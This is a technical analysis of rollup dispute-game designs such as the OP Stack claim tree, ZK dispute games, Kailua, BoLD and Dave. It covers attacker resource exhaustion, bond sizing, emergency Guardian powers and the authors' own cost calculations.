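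If Alice has 1,000 ETH, she can answer eleven of the twelve claims at depth 72. The twelfth stands and defeats her claim at depth 71. Mallory's claim at depth 70 then stands, and so on up the tree until the false root wins. Mallory has put up about 933 ETH for a chance to take everything in the bridge (own calculations).

Alice cannot use her winnings from earlier moves, because the contract pays out only after the game has resolved and two further waits of 3.5 days have passed. Anyone else with 60 ETH can post the missing answer without Alice's permission and without first joining a pool. But the honest side as a whole still needs about as much money as the attacker. If it has replied promptly so far, it has almost 3.5 days to find the money, less any time the attacker censors it.

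L2BEAT lists resource exhaustion among the game's risks and cites an audit by Spearbit (2024). Base acknowledged this risk when it replaced the game. Base's *Proof System* states that an incorrect state can become final if challengers cannot fund every dispute.

### Who gets the bond

When a claim is refuted, its bond goes to the player who posted the leftmost unrefuted response to it, the one about the earliest state. If the claim was at the bottom of the tree, the bond goes to whoever had the contract run the step that refuted it.

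Suppose the 16-step computation now has a true root. Mallory attacks the root with a false hash for state 8, and Alice attacks that claim with the true hash for state 4. Pete wants Mallory's bond, so he accepts her false hash and posts a claim about state 12. Optimism warns that some claims to the right of an honest one are impossible to counter even if they are false, so Pete's answer may still be standing at the end. The leftmost rule gives Alice all of Mallory's bond, whereas Pete would get a share if the contract divided it among all the standing answers.

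The rule works because an honest player can always refute a false rival that is not to the right of the honest answer. But someone still has to refute it, and a freeloader hopes that nobody will.

Suppose Bob attacks the true root with the correct hash for state 8. His attack is bound to fail because the root is also correct. Alice agrees with the hash and defends with the correct hash for state 12. Bob then attacks his own claim by posting a hash for state 4. Alice's and Bob's replies both counter his losing claim, but his is further left. If nobody replies to it, the root still wins, but Bob gets his own bond back and Alice gets nothing for defeating him.

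Alice therefore has to counter Bob's second claim too. Base tells honest players to counter any answer to an honest claim, and any claim that competes with an honest answer and is about the same state or an earlier one. Countering freeloaders is extra work that makes the payments correct but never changes who wins the game.

To counter the freeloader, Alice has to move at depth 3, on the side that Bob was playing for. She inherits Bob's clock, which he may have nearly run out. The designers introduced clock extensions to give Alice time to answer Bob, but Mallory can use the same extra hours to stretch out a dispute.

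An audit by Code4rena (2024) found that the extension was too short at the bottom of the tree. Preparing a large piece of data for the final step required a longer wait than the extension allowed, so an honest player could start to counter a freeloader, run out of time and lose the bonds. An attacker could set this up deliberately. The extension is now 27 hours, which covers the 24-hour wait for the data and leaves three hours to reply.

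### The Guardian

The Guardian, an emergency role held by a group of people, can overrule the game. It can pause withdrawals, cancel individual games by blacklisting them, and change the respected game type, which is the kind of game whose results the bridge accepts. Base's *Bridge Integration* explains that the delay after each game gives the Guardian time to blacklist a wrong result before anyone can use it to withdraw money. The standard delay is 3.5 days.

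In 2024, the Optimism Foundation could use most of these powers. Since July 2025, only Optimism's Security Council has been able to take Guardian actions by default, according to the *Upgrade 16 Proposal*. The Foundation can still trigger a pause, which expires after three months.

If Mallory won the dispute over her false root because Alice ran out of money, the Guardian could cancel the game and save the deposits, but Mallory might lose nothing. Under the current rules, a blacklisted game returns every bond to the person who posted it, whereas Mofi wrote in 2024 that blacklisting would seize an attacker's bonds and make such an attack "deeply unprofitable". The owner of the contract that holds the bonds can still take the money before Mallory withdraws it, but that decision is separate from blacklisting. An attacker who thinks the Guardian will step in may therefore expect to get the bonds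 back.

At these bond sizes, the Security Council probably deters a rich thief more than the honest players do. The Council makes the chain safer today, but relying on it means that one honest participant with a realistic amount of money is not enough to protect the chain.

### The return to permissioned proposals

Optimism opened the game to everyone in June 2024. Two months later, the Foundation went back to a single trusted proposer, as The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported. Three outside audits had found bugs. Code4rena alone found five high-severity and eleven medium-severity bugs in 1,847 lines of code.

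In one of the most serious bugs, an attacker could defeat a valid claim about block 13 by using a computation that ran on to block 14. OP Labs rated this bug high because an attacker could exploit it without playing to the maximum depth. It rated most of the game's other bugs medium because an attacker could reach them only at that depth. Mofi proposed a general disclosure policy based on the same distinction. If exploiting a bug required playing to the maximum depth, OP Labs would disclose it immediately and rely on blacklisting. If the bug was cheap to exploit, the Foundation would restrict proposals before disclosing it. The steep bonds therefore give some protection against mistakes in the contract, although blacklisting with refunds weakens that protection.

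According to Mofi, nobody had exploited any of the bugs. The precaution itself caused delays, because it invalidated every pending withdrawal. A user who had started a withdrawal six days before the fix would have waited 13 days in total, longer than Mallory could hold up a proposal by stalling against a prompt opponent. One Optimism voter objected that nobody outside OP Labs had audited the fixes, and another argued that a chain that often needs its fallback is really relying on its council.

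The fixes were due on September 11, 2024, and open proposals were due to return with them. The developers have continued to find bugs. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two that they fixed in Upgrade 17, which Optimism dates to December 2025. It says that the developers' approach assumes bugs exist.

As with BoLD, there is little public evidence of how the game performs against a determined opponent. Neither Mofi's proposal nor Optimism's reference describes a hostile dispute on a live chain, and two years of routine proposals do not show whether defenders could raise hundreds of ETH within 3.5 days.

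### Which chains use it in late 2026

The claim tree is still the main game on Optimism's own chain. *Upgrade 19*, which took effect in July 2026, made a version called CANNON_KONA, which uses a newer program to compute the rollup's state, the respected game type for chains with open disputes. The upgrade covered OP Mainnet, Ink, Soneium, Unichain, Mode, Metal and Zora.

Optimism's *Upgrade 20* planned a further change to a type called SUPER_CANNON_KONA in September 2026, subject to a vote. Its claims refer to a time instead of a block number, so that one game can eventually cover several chains. Anyone assessing a particular chain can read the respected type from its registry contract.

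An OP Stack chain may restrict who can take part in the game. Optimism's deployment tool starts new chains with a permissioned version, in which only named parties can propose and challenge, and Upgrade 20 leaves permissioned chains permissioned.

In May 2026, Base replaced the tree with a system that combines proofs from secure hardware with validity proofs, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Optimism's list of game types now includes one that settles disputes with validity proofs.

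## Replacing the game with one validity proof

A validity proof can replace the exchange of moves. Somebody posts a claim, somebody else challenges it, and the claim stands only if a proof arrives before a deadline. The OP Stack now has a game of this kind alongside its claim-tree game, and the companies Succinct and RISC Zero make similar ones for OP Stack rollups. An attacker can do much less with the clocks in these games, but a challenge to a true claim forces somebody to produce an expensive proof.

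### One challenge and one deadline

Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game* describes a dispute with a single round. A proposer posts a bond and a hash of the rollup's state. During the challenge window, anyone can challenge the claim by posting a bond, without giving evidence. The challenge sets a new deadline for anyone to submit a proof that the claim is correct. If nobody does, the claim loses.

A successful challenger takes both bonds, according to Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game Mechanics*. If a proof arrives in time, the prover takes the challenger's bond and the proposer gets its bond back.

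Each claim can be challenged only once, because a second challenge could reset the deadline and delay the result again. An attacker gains nothing by challenging its own false claim to keep honest challengers out, because nobody can prove the claim and it loses anyway.

Most claims build on an earlier claim, called the parent. A claim cannot win until its parent wins, and it loses if its parent loses, even if somebody has proved the claim itself. The honest side can therefore defeat a long chain of false claims by challenging the first. But if nobody proves a challenged true claim in time, that claim loses, and so does every honest claim built on it.

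OP Succinct Lite works the same way, and Succinct gives example settings of seven days to challenge and one day to prove. A last-minute challenge adds only a day, whereas a dispute in the claim tree can last 17 days.

The attacker can still overload the honest side in two ways. It can post many false claims, and the honest side must answer each with a bond, though not with a proof. If the honest side misses one, the attacker can empty the bridge. The attacker can also challenge true claims, each of which then needs a proof within the deadline. If a true claim isn't proved in time, no money is released, but the proposer loses its bond and withdrawals are delayed.

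Optimism also warns that some true claims may be impossible to prove. An attacker could fill the rollup with transactions that are unusually hard to prove and then challenge the claim that covers them, and the Guardian would have to intervene. Base puts more of the burden on challengers. Its proposals come with a proof, and anyone who disputes one must also supply proof material.

### Kailua has no deadline for proofs

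The *Design Overview* for RISC Zero's Kailua explains that two contradictory claims are automatically in dispute, so nobody sends a challenge. A rival claim must arrive within a fixed time, but the proof that decides between the claims has no deadline. Neither claim can be confirmed until that proof arrives.

The proof only has to cover part of the claim. Proposers also publish hashes of intermediate states, so if a claim covers 64 blocks and has a hash for every eighth one, a proof needs to cover at most eight blocks.

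One bond covers all of a proposer's claims, and a single proof that one of them is false eliminates the proposer. RISC Zero's *Kailua* puts the worst-case cost of proving one block at $100, and suggests that a bond of 0.08 ETH would cover this and leave $200 for the prover. At $2,000 per ETH, it would leave only $60 (own calculation). RISC Zero also advertises a dispute window that grows when the base layer is congested, but according to its setup guide, the current version lacks this feature.

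### Cartesi's critique

In *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, Coutinho and Teixeira (2025) argue that these designs have the drawbacks of both dispute games and validity proofs. The two helped design Dave, which they use as the benchmark. Their main example is BOB, a rollup that uses Kailua. BOB posts a claim every 12 hours, and each claim covers 21,600 blocks, divided into 3,600 slices of six blocks. They assume that a proof costs $0.33 per block and takes 3.5 minutes.

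The challenge window must still be about a week, even with cheaper proofs, because it has to cover the censorship budget. In *Introducing OP Succinct Lite*, Li advertises one-day finality and gives a 12-hour challenge window as an example, but notes that a rollup with such fast finality would not meet L2BEAT's Stage 1 standard. With a 12-hour window, 12 hours of censorship could be enough to steal everything in the bridge. Users can safely withdraw faster only if somebody proves the claims without waiting for a challenge, which costs as much as running a rollup on validity proofs.

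With a week's claims open at once, an attacker can force the honest side to prove every block in them, which costs about $100,000. Coutinho and Teixeira say a defender who made the proofs one after another would need about a year, but their figures give two years (own calculation). A defender with a hundredth of the necessary capacity would slow the chain to a hundredth of its normal speed. At 400 times BOB's throughput, proving a week's claims would cost $40 million.

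Coutinho and Teixeira also expect honest provers to waste money racing each other, since only the first proof earns the reward. They calculate that if provers decide at random whether to take part, the number of duplicate proofs grows with the square root of the number of provers. This appears to be a mistake, because their equation multiplies the cost of a proof, but not the reward, by the chance of taking part. With that corrected, a reward equal to the cost of ten proofs attracts about ten proofs, however many provers there are (own calculation). The combined cost of the proofs still uses up nearly all of the reward, so provers have little reason to keep hardware ready.

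The last problem is self-refutation, in which an attacker posts a false claim after preparing a proof that it is false. When an honest prover submits a proof, the attacker gets its own in first and recovers its bond, so the honest prover receives nothing for its work. The attacker can also add a second error that takes little computation to prove, while the honest prover has to work on the one that takes more.

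Coutinho and Teixeira recommend paying only for a proof of the earliest error and burning half of each forfeited bond. The attacker then loses

bond ÷ (2 × cost of a proof)

times what the honest prover loses. For a hundredfold advantage, the bond has to be 200 times the cost of a proof. A six-block slice costs about $2, so a bond of about $400 would be enough, and BOB already requires 0.5 ETH, or about $1,000. At 400 times the throughput, Coutinho and Teixeira put the bond at $26,000. That seems to be based on one block instead of a whole slice, which would need about $158,000 (own calculations).

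Self-refutation matters less in OP Succinct Lite and Optimism's game, where defeating a false claim takes a bond and no proof. In a similar attack there, the attacker challenges a true claim and then proves it before the honest side does. The attacker gets its bond back, and each side has paid for one proof. Because the claim wins, the attack costs the honest side money but delays no one. The attacker would spend even less by copying the honest side's proof. Succinct does not list the prover's address among the data that a proof commits to, so anyone deploying the game should check that the contract prevents copying.

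### What the designers argue

Neither RISC Zero nor Succinct seems to have published a direct reply to the critique, but RISC Zero's documentation addresses several of the same problems. Its main argument is that Kailua protects deposits as long as one honest party posts a correct claim on time. Proofs affect only how soon withdrawals go out. Coutinho and Teixeira agree that deposits are safe in this case, so the disagreement is about delay and cost.

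RISC Zero also claims that Sybils have to prove each other's faults "at no added cost to the honest defender". That would be true only if the Sybils competed for each other's bonds, but one attacker who controls them all can leave the proofs to somebody else. In RISC Zero's example, a true claim with two false rivals has to wait for two proofs.

In a reply to Shoup, a supporter of Kailua points to Boundless, a market where a defender can split a large proof into small orders for many provers. Coutinho and Teixeira object that the defender must trust the proving service and pay before collecting any bonds. Needing the cash up front is a real problem, but trust seems less serious, because the contract checks every proof and a bad prover can only fail to deliver.

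To discourage races, Kailua has optional permits, which reserve the reward for a prover who puts up collateral. Coutinho and Teixeira had warned that an attacker could buy up exclusive rights of this kind to stall a dispute. This would not work in Kailua, because anyone can still submit a proof without a permit. But according to RISC Zero, if exactly one permit is active, its holder gets the reward even when somebody else makes the proof. An attacker that obtained the only permit in its own dispute could apparently recover its bond from an honest prover's work. If honest provers waited for the permit to expire, the attacker would lose its collateral, but the dispute would stay open in the meantime.

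### Which objections depend on the price of a proof

Proving an Ethereum block cost about $0.09 on average in April 2025, according to Shoup, and about $0.06 that September, according to Coutinho and Teixeira. Rollup blocks cost more to prove for the same amount of work. Proving a block on Optimism's main chain with Succinct's system cost about $0.21, and Coutinho and Teixeira chose $0.33 as a cautious estimate. These prices have probably fallen since.

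Cheaper proofs reduce the $100,000 bill and the cash a defender needs. At $0.03 per block, BOB's worst week would cost about $9,000 (own calculation). Coutinho and Teixeira reply that rollups intend to grow, and that a 400-fold increase in throughput would cancel a 99.75% fall in price. That is a good argument against using the design on a very fast chain, but it does not apply to a chain that stays small. Cheaper proofs also do not change the week-long window or an attacker's ability to submit its proof first.

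### Proving only the last step

Players can also combine the two methods, as in Dave, by bisecting to a fairly large step, such as one block, and proving only that step. Proving one of BOB's 12-hour claims in full would cost about $7,100 and take one prover 52 days. After 15 halvings, the players would need to prove only one block, which would cost $0.33 and take 3.5 minutes (own calculations). A larger final step needs fewer halvings and state hashes, but its proof costs more.

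Nehab and colleagues calculated that a single-level BoLD game with this kind of final step would require the honest side to commit only 0.1% as much as the attacker. They objected that answering all the false claims at once would take extraordinary computing power. The objection now seems exaggerated for one-block steps, since a thousand such proofs would take one prover about 58 hours (own calculation). Dave needs even less computing power at one time because its matchmaking limits how many opponents the honest party faces.

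Shoup suggests bisecting while there are few false claims and proving the whole claim once there are about ten. One proof then defeats all of them, so the defence costs at most 1.8 ETH, including a 0.16 ETH bond, however many false claims the attacker posts. Shoup estimated that fully proving an hour of Arbitrum's activity would cost about $150 and multiplied this by ten to be safe. Coutinho and Teixeira's later estimate gives about $1,700 for the same work (own calculation), so the safety margin was about right. Skipping bisection would be simpler, but the bond would have to be at least 0.8 ETH to cover the proof.

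*SI-RVP*, a forum proposal, instead moves the bisection off the base layer and proves a single instruction. Its gas costs are measured, but its delay estimate comes from a model.

### A thousand challenges in one day

Suppose a rollup produces a block every two seconds and posts a claim every ten minutes, so each claim covers 300 blocks. With a seven-day challenge window, 1,008 claims are open at any time. Mallory challenges 1,000 true claims at once, and the honest side has 24 hours to prove them.

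At the September 2025 estimates of $0.33 and 3.5 minutes per block, one claim costs $99 and takes one prover 17.5 hours. All of them cost $99,000 and take 17,500 hours of work, so the honest side needs

17,500 ÷ 24 = 730 provers

if none of them is ever idle. A prover here is whatever hardware can prove one block in 3.5 minutes.

Checking the proofs on the base layer would add $100,000 to the cost, assuming 500,000 gas per proof and Shoup's prices of 100 gwei per unit of gas and $2,000 per ETH. At 1 gwei, it would add $1,000.

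The table compares this attack with 1,000 disputes over false claims in the other two designs. Kailua has no deadline, so its figure is the number of provers needed to finish in a day.

| Design | Blocks to prove in each dispute | Proving bill | Provers needed | Gas bill at 100 gwei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the whole claim | 300 | $99,000 | 730 | $100,000 |
| Prove one slice, as in Kailua | 6 | $1,980 | 15 | about $100,000 |
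| Bisect to one block | 1 | $330 | 3 | about $122,000 |

(All figures in this example are own calculations. The last row uses Shoup's estimate of the gas for bisections in Dave and leaves out the time they take.)

Bisection saves a lot of computing but uses more gas, so when gas is expensive it reduces the number of provers much more than it reduces the total cost.

If the rollup posted claims more often, Mallory could not demand much more work. Each claim can be challenged only once, so she can demand proofs for at most roughly a week's blocks, whether they are divided into 168 hourly claims or 1,008 ten-minute claims.

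The defender would have to change its software's settings before the attack, because Succinct's program works on at most eight challenged claims at once by default. If each took four hours, the default time limit for a proof request, the program would save 48 of the 1,000. It would have to start with the oldest, because if one of those lost, all the later claims built on it would lose too.

Succinct recommends a challenger bond of at least ten times the cost of proving a claim, so the bond here would be $990. Mallory would have to put up $990,000 in total, and the provers would eventually recover their costs unless she made the proofs herself. With the 0.001 ETH bond that Succinct's deployment guide gives as an example, she could cause the same work by putting up $2,000.

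A high challenger bond also makes false claims harder to challenge. If Mallory posted 1,000 separate false claims, the honest side would need $990,000 to challenge them all. Her own cost would depend on the proposer's bond, which is set separately and is also 0.001 ETH in the guide's example.

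## Setting bonds so that the attacker runs out of money first

A bond must be large enough that an attacker runs out of money before the honest side does, but the honest side has to post it too. The size matters most in games like BoLD, where the honest side answers every false claim and its costs grow with the attack.

### From a target ratio to a bond

For single-level BoLD, Alvarez and colleagues define the resource ratio as

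(attacker's gas + attacker's bonds) ÷ honest party's extra gas

They leave out the honest party's bond and the gas for posting its claim, because somebody has to post a true claim even without an attack.

With k halvings, each false claim can cost the honest party up to k bisections, one proof and k + 1 timer updates. But below the root, the attacker has to make at least as many bisections as the honest party does. If the honest party makes m of them and there are N false claims, the ratio is therefore at least

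[N × (bond + posting) + m × bisection] ÷ [N × (proof + (k + 1) × update) + (m + 1) × bisection]

where "posting", "bisection", "proof" and "update" stand for the gas that each move costs.

For a ratio of 1, the top must be at least as large as the bottom. The m bisections cancel, and one bisection remains, that of the true root. The condition holds for any N if

bond + posting ≥ proof + (k + 1) × update + bisection

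For a higher ratio R, the attacker's m bisections offset only part of R times the honest party's. The worst case is the longest possible dispute, in which m is N × k, and the condition becomes

bond + posting ≥ R × (proof + (k + 1) × update + bisection) + (R − 1) × k × bisection

N has dropped out again, so a fixed bond guarantees the same ratio against ten false claims or ten thousand.

Shoup's estimates supply most of the inputs: 26 halvings, 500,000 gas per bisection and 300,000 for the proof. Berger and colleagues also put a BoLD move at about 500,000 gas. Shoup's estimate leaves out the updates, so suppose that each costs 100,000 gas, and ignore the small cost of posting a claim. In millions of gas, the bonds are then

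- ratio of 1: 0.3 + (27 × 0.1) + 0.5 = 3.5
- ratio of 10: (10 × 3.5) + (9 × 26 × 0.5) = 152

Gas prices vary too much for a designer to rely on today's price. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)*, written for Arbitrum's governing body, gave a market price of 12 gwei when Arbitrum was planning for 500. The table uses both prices, along with Shoup's 100 gwei (own calculations).

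| Purpose of the bond | Gas | At 12 gwei | At 100 gwei | At 500 gwei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1 | 3.5 million | 0.04 ETH | 0.35 ETH | 1.75 ETH |
| Refund the honest party's gas | 16 million | 0.19 ETH | 1.6 ETH | 8 ETH |
| Ratio of 10 | 152 million | 1.8 ETH | 15.2 ETH | 76 ETH |

The middle row gives a separate requirement. For forfeited bonds to repay the honest party, each must cover a full set of k bisections, a proof and k + 1 updates. A bond that only achieves a ratio of 1 is well below that amount, because the ratio also counts the gas the attacker burns, which the honest party can't recover. A bond large enough to repay the honest party gives a ratio of about 1.8 (own calculation).

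The formula omits computing costs. Alvarez and colleagues consider them much smaller than gas costs and suggest raising the bond slightly to cover them. A slight increase would not be enough if each reply required an expensive machine-learning computation.

### When a larger bond makes defence more expensive

By this measure, a larger bond always looks better. Shoup includes the honest party's own bond, and the answer changes. If an attacker spends its whole budget on bonds, it can post budget ÷ bond false claims, so the honest party needs

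(budget ÷ bond) × gas per false claim + bond

Raising the bond reduces the first part and increases the second. The table shows the total for an attacker with 3 million ETH, based on Shoup's figure of 1.3 ETH of gas per false claim (own calculations).

| Bond (ETH) | False claims | Honest party's gas (ETH) | Gas plus bond (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150,000 | 195,000 | 195,020 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 19,500 | 19,700 |
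| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,950 | 3,950 |
| 20,000 | 150 | 195 | 20,195 |

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which requires a bond equal to the square root of (budget × gas per false claim), or about 2,000 ETH here. The honest party then needs about 4,000 ETH, roughly 1/750 of the attacker's 3 million. If the attacker had four times the budget and the designer had set the bond for that budget, the honest party would need only twice as much.

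Cheaper moves also help. Shoup's "single round Dave" costs 0.08 ETH per false claim, which lowers the best bond to about 500 ETH and the total to about 1,000 ETH.

### Each level multiplies the bond

On Arbitrum, where disputes have three levels, the honest party also has to post bonds at the lower two. If an attacker makes ten false top-level claims that go wrong in ten different blocks, the honest party must post ten bonds at the second level, where the attacker need not post any. If the bonds at the two levels were equal, the honest party would lock up as much as the attacker. For the attacker to pay ten times as much as the honest party, the top-level bond must be at least ten times the second-level bond. The same argument applies to the second and third levels.

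Alvarez and colleagues therefore find that a ratio of R over L levels needs a top-level bond of at least

R^L × base cost

where the base cost is roughly the gas for fighting one false claim at a single level. For a ratio of 1, each level only has to add its own gas to the bond below, so the top-level bond is at most about L × base cost. With three levels and a base cost of 1 ETH, the minimum bonds would be roughly as follows (own calculations, which leave out the smaller gas terms for ratios above 1):

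| Target ratio | Lowest level (ETH) | Middle level (ETH) | Top level (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Coutinho argued against BoLD by making the same calculation in dollars. If hardware and fees cost $1,000 per challenge, a ratio of 10 requires a top-level bond of $1 million, and a ratio of 100 requires $1 billion. Coutinho considered 10 too low for a chain holding billions of dollars and saw no reasonable setting.

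Offchain Labs does not really dispute the growth. In its April 2024 documentation, Arbitrum aimed for a ratio of 10 and estimated that resolving one false claim would then cost honest parties about $16 million. In its current guide, it proposes a ratio of 6.46, assuming a gas price of 500 gwei. The bonds reflect this, since 3,600 ETH is about 6.5 times 555 ETH, which is about seven times 79 ETH. According to the guide, a ratio of 1,000 would need a bond of 1 million ETH. That seems far too low for three levels, because multiplying even the present 79 ETH bond by 1,000 twice gives 79 million ETH (own calculation).

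The 6.46 figure excludes the honest party's top-level bond, which matters a lot in a small attack. The table covers an attacker who posts only top-level claims, each wrong in a different block, and it excludes gas (own calculations).

| False top-level claims | Attacker's bonds (ETH) | All honest bonds (ETH) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 4,155 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 36,000 | 9,150 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 59,100 | 6.1 |
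| 833 | about 3 million | 465,915 | 6.4 |

Delphi Digital states that a ratio above 1 always gives the defender an economic advantage. Against a single false claim, though, the honest side has to lock up more money upfront than the attacker does, even though only the honest side gets its bonds back.

The assumed gas price also limits the ratio. Dividing 3,600 ETH by 6.46 three times gives a base cost of about 13 ETH at 500 gwei. At 12 gwei the base cost would be about 0.3 ETH, and the same top-level bond could support a ratio of about 22, with lower bonds of roughly 160 and 7 ETH. But if gas then rose to 500 gwei during an attack, the 7 ETH bond would no longer cover the gas for fighting one false history (own calculations). Arbitrum has accepted a lower ratio at normal gas prices to be safe at high ones, which seems sensible because a large attack would push up the price of gas.

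Steep bonds also make low-level claims cheap. For the price of one top-level claim, an attacker can post six false big-step histories or 45 false small-step ones (own calculation), and each may need a separate reply. Alvarez and colleagues warn that this makes it easier to exhaust the honest side's computing capacity or the base layer's space. Nearly equal bonds would limit the number of low-level claims, but the honest side might then have to match the attacker's spending.

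### Bonds that rise with the number of rivals

A fixed bond forces the designer to guess the attacker's budget. Alvarez and colleagues describe an alternative in which the first claim costs one base bond, the second costs two, the third three, and so on. An attacker who posts N false claims pays

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) ÷ 2 base bonds

The attacker may be able to post all N of its false claims before the true one, which then costs N + 1 base bonds. With 100 false claims, the attacker pays 5,050 base bonds and the honest party pays 101, a ratio of 50 before gas. The ratio grows with the number of false claims, reaching 500 at 1,000 claims (own calculations).

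Shoup sets the base bond equal to the gas cost of fighting one false claim, which is 1.3 ETH. An attacker with 3 million ETH could then post about 2,150 false claims, and the honest party would need about 5,600 ETH for its bond and gas (own calculation). That is about 40% more than with the best fixed bond, but this method doesn't require knowing the attacker's budget in advance, and a proposer locks up only 1.3 ETH on an ordinary day.

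The bond is low only until the attack begins. If the true claim arrives last, its bond is about 2,800 ETH, so a small defender who could have afforded the bond before the attack may no longer be able to. Posting the true claim early would avoid this, but designers usually assume that the attacker controls the order of transactions and could prevent it.

The benefit shrinks as levels are added. Suppose again that the attacker posts 100 false top-level claims, but there are now two levels. The honest party must post a history for each of 100 disputed blocks. The bond rises separately within each block, so the attacker can spread its money across them and post ten false histories in each, for 55 base bonds per block, or 5,500 in total. The honest party posts last in each block and pays 11, or 1,100 in total. Over both levels, the attacker pays 10,550 and the honest party 1,201, so the ratio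 drops from 50 with one level to about 9 with two (own calculation).

In general, Alvarez and colleagues estimate that the ratio grows in proportion to

N^(1 ÷ 2^(L − 1))

With N top-level claims, the ratio is N for one level, the square root of N for two and the fourth root for three. Multiplying the number of top-level claims by 10,000 would therefore raise the ratio 10,000-fold with one level, 100-fold with two and tenfold with three (own calculation). The estimate assumes that the attacker does best by spending equally at each level, which they believe but did not prove. They consider rising bonds practical for one or two levels and prefer fixed, steep bonds for three or more.

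### One attack of three million ETH

Nehab and colleagues compare four designs under an attack that costs 3 million ETH. They designed PRT and Dave, so the figures for BoLD come from its competitors.

| Design | Honest bond (ETH) | Honest expenses (ETH) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

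The cost figures agree well with estimates from BoLD's side. For single-level BoLD, Shoup, who helped design it, splits the money differently but gets the same total of about 4,000 ETH. For three levels, dividing 3 million ETH by Arbitrum's ratio of 6.46 gives about 464,000 ETH (own calculation).

Dave's figure of 7 ETH may be too low, because Shoup adds 0.03 ETH to each match for checking a proof. The honest party plays up to 141 matches without censorship and 201 with it, so its gas could reach 11 or 16 ETH respectively (own calculations). Both amounts are still tiny compared with 3 million.

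These delays exclude censorship, which makes Dave look better than it should. With a full week of censorship, BoLD takes about two weeks, Dave about seven and PRT 23. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* lists three weeks for Dave in a similar table for a 1 million ETH attack, but that figure fits only the faster version of Dave, which still lacks a proof.

Nehab and colleagues also report that the honest side needs 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to burn in three-level BoLD, and at least 51% in the OP Stack's game. They credit both figures to Donno, a researcher at L2BEAT, and the BoLD figure to Offchain Labs as well. But they also say that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest side's money would win in BoLD, which puts the figure at 15.4% (1 ÷ 6.5). The 461,539 in their table also matches 15.4%, since it is 3 million ÷ 6.5.

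The likely explanation is that 13.4% measures something else. Arbitrum's guide has the attacker spending $6.46 for every $1 of defence. The honest side then spends

- 1 ÷ 6.46 = 15.5% of what the attacker spends
- 1 ÷ (1 + 6.46) = 13.4% of what both sides spend together

So 13.4% appears to be the honest share of the combined total. The figures match to the last digit given, but neither source confirms this interpretation. A defender who took the percentage literally would set aside about 402,000 ETH against this attack and be about 60,000 ETH short (own calculation).

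The same mistake would matter more for the OP Stack. Read literally, 51% means the honest side needs about half the attacker's budget, or 1.5 million ETH here. If 51% is instead a share of the two sides' combined total, the honest side needs slightly more than the attacker's whole budget, or about 3.1 million ETH. The second reading fits the bond schedule, in which each reply costs 9.5% more than the move it answers. It also fits *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, which lists 1 million ETH of honest expenses against an attack of the same size.

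An attack using 3 million ETH would cost $6 billion at $2,000 per ETH. Shoup counted only about 1 million ETH in Arbitrum's bridge in April 2025, but the chain also holds other tokens, and Berger and colleagues put the assets at stake at about $10 billion. A thief with a good chance of taking all of that could justify the expense. Defending three-level BoLD against such an attack would require more than $900 million (own calculation), which would be hard to raise in a week even for the owners of $10 billion in assets.

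### Who can afford a high bond, and who can afford a low one

High bonds in BoLD limit the number of false claims and make people pay for causing delay. Arbitrum's guide calculates the cost of delay from the $3.4 billion in the bridge in October 2024. At 5% a year, an extra week of waiting costs users about $3.27 million, so the guide recommends a bond above $3.7 million. The 3,600 ETH bond was worth about $9.2 million at the guide's ETH price (own calculation). Delay alone would therefore justify less than half of it, and most of the rest seems to be due to BoLD having three levels.

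BoLD only partly excludes small defenders, because bisections need no bond and anyone can make them for a claim that somebody else has posted. In a single-level game, a defender with 10 ETH could pay for the moves against about seven false claims (own calculation), as long as someone richer had posted the true one. With three levels, the same defender could get stuck at the first disputed block, where continuing takes 555 ETH.

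Low bonds let small defenders post claims themselves, but they also let an attacker post more claims. Whether this is dangerous depends on who has to dispute the extra claims. In BoLD the honest side does, as the 20 ETH row in the earlier table shows, whereas in Dave false claims are mostly matched against one another. Nehab and colleagues argue that Dave would therefore be secure even without bonds, and that its bond mainly serves to refund the winner. This is a good argument about theft, since halving the bond doubles the number of false claims an attacker can afford but adds only a round or so. It doesn't address delay, which a low bond still makes cheap to cause.

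Even the suggested 3 ETH is more than a refund requires. Nehab and colleagues charge for three matches in each of 21 rounds, but a single false claim can be in only one match per round, for a total cost of about 1 ETH. Coutinho and Teixeira later gave Dave's collateral as 1 ETH. For a game like Dave, it would make sense to calculate the refund first and then raise the bond to what the chain's users think a delay costs them. A designer of a game like BoLD has less freedom, because a bond set low enough to be accessible could let a rich attacker win.

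Letting winners reuse their money, as in *BATTLE for Bitcoin*, also reduces the starting capital needed. The surviving claimant there can face twice as many challengers in each round as in the last. Starting with one opponent, it could defeat a total of 1,023 in ten rounds (own calculation). This works only if the contract pays out between rounds.

### Pooled bonds

Offchain Labs responds to the criticism that high bonds exclude people by pointing to its pooling contract, which lets strangers jointly fund a specific claim. With 1 ETH each, 3,600 people could post a top-level claim, and at 5% a year each would forgo about 0.002 ETH in interest over two weeks (own calculation). Arbitrum's guide argues that, because of pooling, high bonds do not harm decentralisation.

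That is too strong, because contributors still have to know that the claim is true. Anyone can create a pool, so an attacker could create one for a false claim and invite the public to join. A contributor who does not run a node, or trust somebody who does, cannot tell that pool from one for a true claim and could lose the whole contribution.

Time is a bigger problem at the lower levels. People can fill a pool for the top-level claim as soon as they can compute the result, and Arbitrum expects its foundation to run a proposer with its own or the community's money. The first 3,600 ETH will therefore probably be available. But nobody knows which blocks an attacker will dispute, so contributors can promise money in advance but cannot commit it to a particular history until the dispute reaches that block. If an attacker posted 100 false top-level claims, the honest side would have to raise 55,500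 ETH, or about $111 million, and divide it correctly among 100 histories while the false claims gained time (own calculation).

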